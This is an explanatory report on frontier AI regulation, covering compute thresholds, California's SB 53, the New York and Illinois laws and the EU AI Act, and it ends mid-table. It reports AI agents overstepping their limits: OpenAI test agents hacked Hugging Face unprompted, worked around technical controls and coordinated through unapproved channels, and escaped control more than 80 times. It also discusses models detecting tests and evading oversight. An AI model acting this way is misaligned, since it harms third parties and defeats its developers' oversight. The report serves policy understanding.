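# Regulating the Pace and Transparency of AI Progress: Laws and Proposals on Disclosure, Approval, Speed and Control

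## What can be regulated: disclosure, release, speed and control

Frontier AI regulation consists of laws and proposals that apply to the few companies training the most capable AI models. Legislators usually call these companies frontier developers and identify them by their revenue and the amount of computation they use in training. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known examples. The European Union, California and New York have enacted rules for these companies since 2024. The United States Congress has debated several bills but passed none.

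These laws and bills differ most in what they regulate. A legislature can regulate what developers disclose, what they release, how fast they advance, or who controls what they build. Choosing among these requires some knowledge of how a company makes a model and how much of that work outsiders can see.

### From training data to release

A model is a large collection of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, developers start by collecting text, images and other material, much of it from the internet, and filtering out duplicates and harmful content. In the next stage, pretraining, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months while the model processes billions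 or trillions of examples and the training software adjusts the weights to reduce the model's errors. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet fit for any particular job. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which largely explains why so few companies do it.

Outsiders see very little of this stage. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on how much they make public, and found that training data and training compute (the computation used in training) were among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, though the two averages are not strictly comparable because the index changed its questions and its list of companies. Still, some companies clearly disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs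 published its model's training compute in 2024 but withheld the figure in 2025, though it remained one of the more open companies on the list.

Further training, called post-training, turns the base model into something people can use. Developers train it on examples of the behaviour they want. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones, as judged by human raters or, in mathematics and programming, by an automatic check of the answer. Developers then combine the model with other software, such as filters that block harmful requests or tools that let it browse the web and run programs. An AI agent is a system that uses such tools to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision.

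Developers alternate this further training with testing, about which more is publicly known. Companies commonly publish results on their models' capabilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found that they often describe their methods in too little detail for anyone to repeat the tests, and that only some let outside evaluators examine a model before release. No company in the index adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions that were in its training data. Even with full disclosure, a dangerous capability could go undetected until after deployment, because models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

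Companies use models internally before releasing them, and sometimes instead of releasing them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines this internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. The internal version can differ much from the one customers get. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which developers build to comply with any request, and internal systems that can access the company's private code and start new training runs. Some of these systems already help write the software and run the research used to develop their successors.

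Outsiders know less about internal deployment than about any other stage. It produces none of the user complaints, research studies and press stories that a public product generates whether or not the company cooperates. Kwon and Casper argue that a regulator cannot find out independently which internal systems exist, what they can do or what the company uses them for. They contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work on site and see monitoring data as it comes in. They also describe internal deployment as "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it", since what a company does with its best model today affects what it can sell next year. In April 2025, Stix and colleagues forecast that companies would keep a growing number of advanced systems in-house, possibly for their whole working life, because competitors cannot copy systems they never see. That secrecy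 also makes the forecast hard to check.

Release is the stage the public knows. Most developers run the model on their own computers and let customers use it through an app or a programming interface. Some publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Outsiders can then examine the model itself, but the developer can never recall it. Even after release, much stays hidden, including how people use the model and how it affects the economy. Some of this secrecy is legitimate because companies have trade secrets to protect. But it also means that a legislature that imposes duties at release learns about a model only after the developer has made decisions about data, training and internal use.

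### Training compute

Legislators therefore chose training compute, which they could measure before a model exists. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defines it as the total number of operations a computer performs to train a model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. This total is different from the speed of the chips, which is the number of operations they perform per second.

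Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at its rated speed. To reach 10²⁶ operations, a developer would need roughly 530,000 weeks of chip time, or 20,000 chips running for half a year. The same 20,000 chips would reach 10²⁵ in under three weeks. In practice, both would take more chips or more time, because chips rarely run at their rated speed.

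The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a large scale. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to notify the government of models above 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded the lower threshold in April 2025, and only two exceeded the higher one. Those counts are now old, and more models will exceed any fixed threshold over time because the compute used to train leading models is growing four- or fivefold a year.

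The case for using compute is mostly practical. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, a pattern researchers call a scaling law. A developer can estimate how much it will use before training starts, and the company that rents out the chips can confirm the figure without learning how the model works. Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a threshold spares small firms. Heim and Koessler add that evasion is largely self-defeating, because a developer that cuts its compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the main attraction of compute as an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance.

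Training compute has become a less reliable measure of capability since legislators adopted it. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute each year. In 2024, Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning typically used only about 1% as many operations. But post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributed recent progress increasingly to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use, neither of which is included in a count of pretraining compute. The report also describes distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model can inherit much of the large one's ability with little training compute of its own, so distillation is an exception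 to the claim that evading a compute threshold is self-defeating.

Compute is still useful as a measure, but these problems limit what it can be used for. Heim and Koessler themselves want it to serve only as a first filter, to identify which models a regulator should examine. What a developer must do should then depend on closer tests of the model.

### Four things a law can act on

**Disclosure.** A transparency obligation is a legal duty to publish information about a model, its risks or the developer's safety practices, or to report it to an authority. The information might include test results, safety plans, internal uses and accidents. The developer can still build and sell what it likes, just as a food manufacturer that must list its ingredients can still choose the recipe. The duty's effect therefore depends on whether anyone checks the information and whether customers, investors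 or officials act on it.

**Release.** Under an approval regime, a developer may not release a model until an authority permits it. If the permission covers the company's right to operate, the regime is called licensing. Pharmacies likewise cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has approved it. Kwon and Casper point out that American drug companies must also submit trial protocols and results before and during testing, well ahead of any sale. Unlike a drug company, which does not use its unapproved medicine to invent the next one, an AI developer can get a great deal of use out of a model it has never released. An approval rule that applied only to sales would not cover that use.

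**Speed.** A legislature could limit how fast capabilities advance without limiting how far they eventually go. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls this pacing and distinguishes it from halting. In his proposal, developers would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. AI has no agreed unit of speed, so a regulator would first have to choose one, perhaps the growth in compute from one training run to the next, or how long a developer waits before using a new model to work on its successor.

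**Control.** Laws could also regulate who commands the finished system. A legislature could require more than one person to approve important decisions about AI inside a company or government, much as many clubs require two signatures on their bank account. Such rules would aim to prevent concentrated power, meaning control over AI, or over a state by means of AI, by so few people that nobody else can check them. Stix and colleagues describe a scenario in which a company uses its internal models to improve those same models very quickly, gains power that outsiders fail to notice, and becomes able to disrupt democratic institutions. No one has observed this, but disclosure rules or limits on speed might not prevent it.

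Disclosure, release, speed and control are separate matters. A developer could publish every test result and still multiply its training compute fivefold each year, and a government laboratory could spend a decade on one model without telling anybody. Companies can also release models while disclosing little about them. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba have all published the weights of leading models for anyone to download, yet they averaged only 30 out of 100 in the transparency index by Wan and colleagues. Approval doesn't determine who controls a model either, since a model can pass every safety test and belong entirely to one firm.

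Slowing AI development and spreading control over it sometimes conflict. Publishing a model's weights spreads control widely, but it also gives rivals the technology and so may speed up the race. An agreement among the leading companies to slow down would leave a handful of executives in control of the technology's pace unless governments took part.

Enforcing most of the stronger rules requires some form of disclosure, even if only to a regulator. An official cannot hold a developer to a speed limit, or judge a request for approval, without reliable information from inside the company. Amodei's plan for pacing begins by giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to each developer, much as regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks. He calls this access the key to verifying any promise about pace.

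### The events of 2026

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers store and share code (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). Nobody had asked the agents to attack it. The damage was small, but Amodei wrote that similar, less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that he feared far worse from more capable agents. Later that month, members of the House unveiled a bill to let the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September senators from both parties demanded information from OpenAI, which replied that it had investigated extensively and published a detailed report (ABC News, 2026, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI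 on breach of AI startup*). The Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that the companies could regulate themselves (Roll Call, 2026, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*). Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their choice (Crowell & Moring, 2026, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*). That question combines worries about AI with anger at data centers, and Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many votes outside certain local contests. He still thinks the result makes strong AI legislation much more likely, although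 President Trump, who opposes binding rules, keeps his veto and most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate.

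## California's SB 53 and the state laws that followed: publish and report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, was the first American state law written specifically for frontier developers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In 2024 he had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047. That bill would have made the largest developers undergo outside safety audits, build an emergency "kill switch" and accept clearer legal liability for harm, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, left the audits out of SB 53, which mostly requires transparency. A large developer must write down how it manages catastrophic risks, follow what it wrote, and report certain facts to the public or the state. It does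 not need official approval to train, use or sell a model.

### Who the law covers

The statute defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training such a model, even if it never releases the model. It becomes a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The full text is in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

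Most of SB 53's duties apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer must publish a basic report with each new frontier model, with details such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not make materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the penalties section covers only large frontier developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller one that ignores these duties.

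SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. Ten thousand small frauds committed with the same model would probably not qualify, because they are not a single incident.

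### What companies publish and what they send to the state

The main document is the safety framework, which every large developer must publish on its website and review at least once a year. It must cover ten subjects. These include how the company decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risks of internal deployment, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

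Developers choose what to say in these disclosures. An analysis for a California State Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for the disclosures and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risks. On a literal reading, a developer could satisfy the item on outside evaluators by explaining that it rarely uses them.

Once the company publishes its framework, however, the law requires it to comply. The Attorney General can now sue a developer that breaks its own safety policy, whereas before 2026 the developer risked bad publicity. The company can still rewrite the policy, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

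A large developer must also publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and how much outsiders took part, at or before the release of a new frontier model. The summaries can go in the long technical documents, usually called system cards, that companies already publish with their models.

Other information goes only to the state. A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services, the agency that coordinates California's response to disasters, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. It must do this every three months unless it sets another reasonable schedule. The company must also report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within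 24 hours.

| Information | Who receives it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework and changes to it | The public, with redactions where the law allows |
| Report at release, with summaries of risk assessments | The public, with redactions where the law allows |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Office of Emergency Services |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services, which must produce anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
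| Protected reports from employees to the state | Attorney General, who must produce anonymised yearly summaries from 2027 |
| Full risk assessments and redacted passages | No one outside the company, as a rule |

The statute exempts the incident reports, internal-use reports and employee reports from California's Public Records Act, so journalists cannot obtain them by request. The Legislature reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. Companies may redact their public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

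As a result, the public receives the least information about internal deployment, the stage that outsiders know least about. The state gets only a summary that the company wrote. SB 53 does not give the Office of Emergency Services inspectors or a right to examine the model, which is one reason for the proposals to put outside evaluators inside the companies.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

The state therefore depends partly on employees to report when a company's account is wrong. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing or silencing a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with the power to investigate, but not reports to journalists.

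Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must give the employee who made a report monthly updates on its investigation. Every quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused. If a retaliation dispute reaches court, the employee has to show only that the report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the stricter standard of clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report. It may also have to pay the employee's legal fees.

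These protections cover only employees whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who notices something alarming while working on a different problem may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects that engineer for reporting a violation of SB 53, but much of what might worry an engineer about a new model would not be illegal.

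Only the Attorney General can sue for breaches of the disclosure rules. Penalties depend on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and apply to missing documents, misleading statements, unreported incidents and failures to follow the framework. For a company that just qualifies as large, with revenue of $500 million, the maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The share is far smaller for the leading companies. The European Union, by contrast, ties its maximum fines to worldwide turnover.

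### Calculating whether a model is covered

A developer can estimate in advance whether a model will exceed 10²⁶ operations by using a common rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are roughly the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, happen as the token passes through the model, and the other four or so go into working out how to adjust the parameters. Many large models use only some of their parameters for any given token, and for those models only the parameters used count.

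Take a model with 400 billion active parameters and 40 trillion training tokens:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (4 × 10¹³) = 9.6 × 10²⁵

The result is 4% below the threshold, so pretraining alone does not make this a frontier model. SB 53 also counts the computing power used for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so the developer has 4 × 10²⁴ operations left before the law applies.

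In 2024 that would usually have been enough, since fine-tuning typically added about 1%, which would bring this model to about 9.7 × 10²⁵. It might not be enough today. Further training on 1.7 trillion tokens would use up the remainder, and reinforcement learning would do so sooner because the model must first write the answers it learns from, which takes roughly two more operations per parameter for each token. At eight operations instead of six, the developer would reach the threshold after about 1.25 trillion tokens, or 125 million attempts at problems averaging 10,000 tokens each. A company could therefore become a frontier developer some months into post-training, even if its model was outside the law at the start.

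The rule is less clear when two companies are involved. Suppose the first company publishes the weights of this model at 9.6 × 10²⁵ operations, and a second downloads them and adds 5 × 10²⁴ of its own, which brings the total above the threshold. The statute defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use", and the second company used only a twentieth of the threshold. Both companies probably fall outside the law, even though the resulting model is above the threshold.

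### Why compute thresholds age

Because SB 53 uses training compute to define which models it covers, equally capable models could fall outside the law as training methods improve. Suppose the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every year. Two years after the law passed, a company could use 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that required 10²⁶ when it passed, and would have no duties under SB 53 for the new model.

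Distillation widens the gap. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, less than 2% of the threshold, even if a much larger model generated much of the training text. SB 53 has no provision counting the larger model's compute towards the smaller one's total. If one company builds both, it must still have a framework because of the large model, but it does not have to publish a risk report when it releases the small one. If a different company trains the small model on a rival's outputs, the law may not apply to that company.

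Compute used to run the model after training doesn't count either. Generating one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so the 400-billion-parameter model in the example needs about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations for a 1,000-token answer. If the developer lets it reason for a million tokens first, the figure rises to about 8 × 10¹⁷. The longer reasoning may let the model solve problems it would otherwise get wrong, but its training compute stays the same.

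The threshold can also become too broad as companies well behind the leaders begin to exceed it. The Legislature anticipated some of this and required California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions. The department must prefer tests that developers can apply before training starts and that outsiders can verify. Training compute does well on both criteria, unlike most direct measures of capability, so the department may find it hard to recommend a replacement. Its recommendations also take effect only if the Legislature amends the statute.

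### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2025, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed that the law instead identify the large companies at the frontier, for instance by their annual spending on AI research and development, and then regulate those companies' conduct as a whole. Financial regulators similarly supervise a bank and not only each loan it makes.

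This approach addresses many of legislators' concerns. Whether a company protects its weights, monitors its internal agents or listens to its safety staff depends on the organisation and doesn't change when one of its models falls 4% short of a threshold. A spending test would also still work if companies shifted from pretraining to reinforcement learning or distillation, since they have to pay for all of them.

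SB 53's heavier duties already depend on a developer's revenue. But a laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing could train the most powerful model in the world without having to publish a framework or report on its internal use of the model. A threshold based on research spending would cover such a laboratory.

A spending test also has problems. Accountants have some freedom in deciding what counts as AI research, and a retailer with a large budget for product recommendations might exceed the limit without building anything close to a frontier model. A frugal company could build a dangerous model while spending less than the limit. Legislators could cover any company that either spends above a certain amount or trains a model above a certain size. That would close most of the gaps in each test, but it would also cover some firms that pose little risk.

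### New York and Illinois

Two more states have since adopted versions of the California law. New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it to bring it closer to SB 53. Illinois enacted SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), describes the three as sharing one core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds. These are the main differences:

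| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| Regulator | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
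| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York gave the work to the department that supervises banks and insurers, which has long experience of examining companies. Illinois made the larger change by requiring large frontier developers to have an annual audit. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer if that is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must have no financial interest in the company, according to a summary of the act by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments. The company must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days.

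The auditor checks whether the company complies with its own framework. A company with a modest framework could therefore pass easily, while one that promised more could fail. But an auditor can catch a developer that never ran the tests it described, which nobody in California has a routine way to discover.

Lawyers disagree about when some of the other Illinois duties begin. Wilson Sonsini says the duty to have a framework begins in 2028, along with the audits, while McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, gives 2028 as the start date for the transparency reports. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois must also identify federal rules on incident reporting, risk mitigation and audits that are at least as strict as its own, so that companies can meet the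 state's requirements by following them. California has a similar provision, but only for incident reports. Both provisions depend on future federal rules, but the Trump administration has tried to displace state AI laws without creating comparable federal duties.

### What disclosure has produced since January 2026

In February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, Wiener said it was too soon to judge the law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). There is now more evidence, but still only from California.

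The safety frameworks are the law's most visible product, but it is hard to say how much the law added. The Legislature acknowledged in the statute that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, predates SB 53. The law did make such documents binding, and the first dispute over that came within weeks.

#### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

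In early February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. It was the first OpenAI model that the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. At that level, the company's framework called for safeguards to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without those safeguards and so might have violated SB 53 (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

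OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It said the extra safeguards applied only to a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, based on indirect tests and its own experts' judgment, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it. It also admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified the point in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous. The Midas Project added that if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have fixed it before the release.

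Nolan reported that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The office sued OpenAI nine months later, mainly over other events.

The Midas Project could make its complaint only because OpenAI had published both a framework and a safety report, which outsiders could compare. Transparency obligations are meant to allow this kind of check. But the dispute also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because critics can more easily hold them to precise promises. SB 53 has an exception for misleading statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, but none for breaking the framework itself, which is another reason to promise little. An annual audit on the Illinois model would not remove the problem, since the auditor would have to interpret the same sentences.

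#### The incident the law did not cover

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was the most serious test yet of the rules on incident reports. Hugging Face announced a breach of its systems on 16 July. OpenAI disclosed days later that its own models were responsible, KQED reported. California's emergency-services office played no part in revealing the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

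The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which covers four situations:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or takes them without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit that behaviour.

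OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. Only the fourth situation is arguable. OpenAI said that agents could now work around technical controls and collaborate through unapproved channels, and the test they were taking measured hacking, not deception of OpenAI. But it is a matter of judgment whether the agents "deceived" the company and whether the episode showed an increased risk of catastrophe. New York and Illinois had copied much of California's definition along with the rest of the template. In a commentary, the Institute for Law & AI considered whether the breach triggered mandatory reporting under any of the three states' laws and concluded that the answer "seems far from clear".

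Even with a lower threshold, a company that monitors its agents poorly would have less to report, because the deadline runs from the day the company discovers an incident. OpenAI says it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* (2026) notes that AI companies have often disclosed such breakouts weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them.

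OpenAI drew a similar conclusion and asked California to strengthen the law. Its proposal would require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). This requirement would cover the stage at which the Hugging Face attack began. In September the company published a policy for disclosing incidents and said it would lean towards openness even when it was unsure how much an incident mattered.

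The public does not know how many incidents companies have reported under SB 53. The office accepts confidential filings through its California Cybersecurity Integration Center, and its first anonymised yearly summary is not due until 2027.

#### The lawsuit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta's office announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office sued OpenAI on 16 November, accusing the company of testing models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missing signs that agents had already escaped, and misleading the public about its safeguards.

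The state claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and that the company's testing created a public nuisance. Both claims are based on much older law than SB 53, and neither requires the attack to count as a critical safety incident.

OpenAI told the Attorney General that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. These are the company's own reports of losing control, not confirmed cyberattacks, as IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes. The public learned the figure from an investigation and a lawsuit, ten months after the state's disclosure law took effect. The state also alleges that OpenAI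 answered its subpoenas with little more than published material and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI disputes this account. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told CBS News that the company had made an extensive and transparent effort to address the problem since July and would keep working with the Attorney General's office, and that the suit singled it out for a difficulty every major laboratory had found. Disclosures by Anthropic and Meta partly support the last point. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that both companies disclosed similar breakouts soon after OpenAI did, and that none of these triggered California's law either.

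No court has ruled on the claims. The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If the court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation by both OpenAI entities named in the suit, the total would be $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. But a court could count violations differently, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state is also seeking a court order requiring OpenAI to develop and test its models safely, which could matter more than the money.

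#### Measured transparency

The latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, by Wan and colleagues, came out in December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, so it cannot show whether the law has made companies more open. The index gives a company one point for each of 100 pieces of information it discloses about how it built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

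The index's next edition will offer a comparison, but SB 53 may not change the scores much. The law does not require companies to disclose their training data or training compute, two of the subjects on which they score lowest. Any improvement it brings should appear in the scores for risk assessments and outside evaluation.

#### Proposals to strengthen the law

By September, Wiener thought settling for the narrower law had been a mistake, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Newsom also changed course. On 18 September, he ordered state agencies to consult experts and recommend amendments, including a definition of critical safety incidents that would cover loss of control like that in the Hugging Face incident, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026).

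The recommendations followed on 18 November and went well beyond reporting. The state would set baseline safety standards, which SB 53 leaves to each company, and independent bodies would test models during training, development and deployment, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have to report more kinds of incident and develop verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Most of these measures would need legislation to become binding, and together they would restore much of what Newsom vetoed in 2024.

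## The European Union's AI Act: documents for a regulator that can fine

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act already gives a regulator several of the powers that California's officials recommended in November 2026. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand documents from the companies that make the most capable models, test the models itself, order a company to withdraw one, and impose fines. The Act became law in August 2024. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many kinds of task, have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. These rules cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based.

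### Duties for all models and for the largest

The Act uses the term "provider" for a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, explain the model's abilities and limits to businesses that build on it, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of its training content. Providers of open-source models can skip some of the documentation, but Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) notes that they lose this exemption if the model poses systemic risk.

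The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's threshold, so the model that fell 4% short of SB 53 in the earlier example would be far above the European line. Its provider would have four further duties:

- to evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave
- to assess and reduce systemic risks
- to report serious incidents
- to protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack

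A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. To rebut the presumption of systemic risk, the provider must submit evidence with this notification that its model is an exception. For example, it might show that an inefficient training run produced a model that scores far below the leading models on standard tests. If the Commission rejects the evidence, the further duties apply.

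The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of parameters or registered users. The Act could therefore cover a small distilled model that SB 53 would not. In June 2026, the Commission appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts. According to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, a simple majority of the panel can issue a formal alert, which may lead the Commission to request information, evaluate the model or designate it.

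### The Code of Practice

The Act states the duties for systemic-risk models in a few sentences. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in another way that they comply with the Act. The chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, while the chapter on safety and security applies only to those whose models pose systemic risk.

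The safety chapter first requires a framework describing how the company assesses and limits these risks. For each risk, the company must define levels of danger, including at least one that its models have not yet reached, and estimate when they will reach it. It also decides in advance how much risk is acceptable. As in California, the company sets this limit itself, but the Code prescribes the steps for doing so. The Code also names four risks that every framework must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, receives the framework without redactions.

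For each model, the company must also send the AI Office a report by the time of release, or up to 15 working days later if it provides an interim version first. The report explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and gives its test results, with samples of what the testers asked and how the model answered. Officials can use these samples to judge the quality of a test, which they couldn't do from a score alone. The public sees less, because the Code requires companies to publish summaries of the framework and report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

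The Code also requires companies to have independent outside evaluators test the model. A company can skip this testing if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it looked for qualified evaluators and found none. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described outside testing of very capable models as an obligation under the Act itself, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). But the Act's text requires only that providers evaluate their models, so a company that has not signed the Code could dispute her reading.

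The deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm:

| What the model caused or helped to cause | Deadline for the first report |
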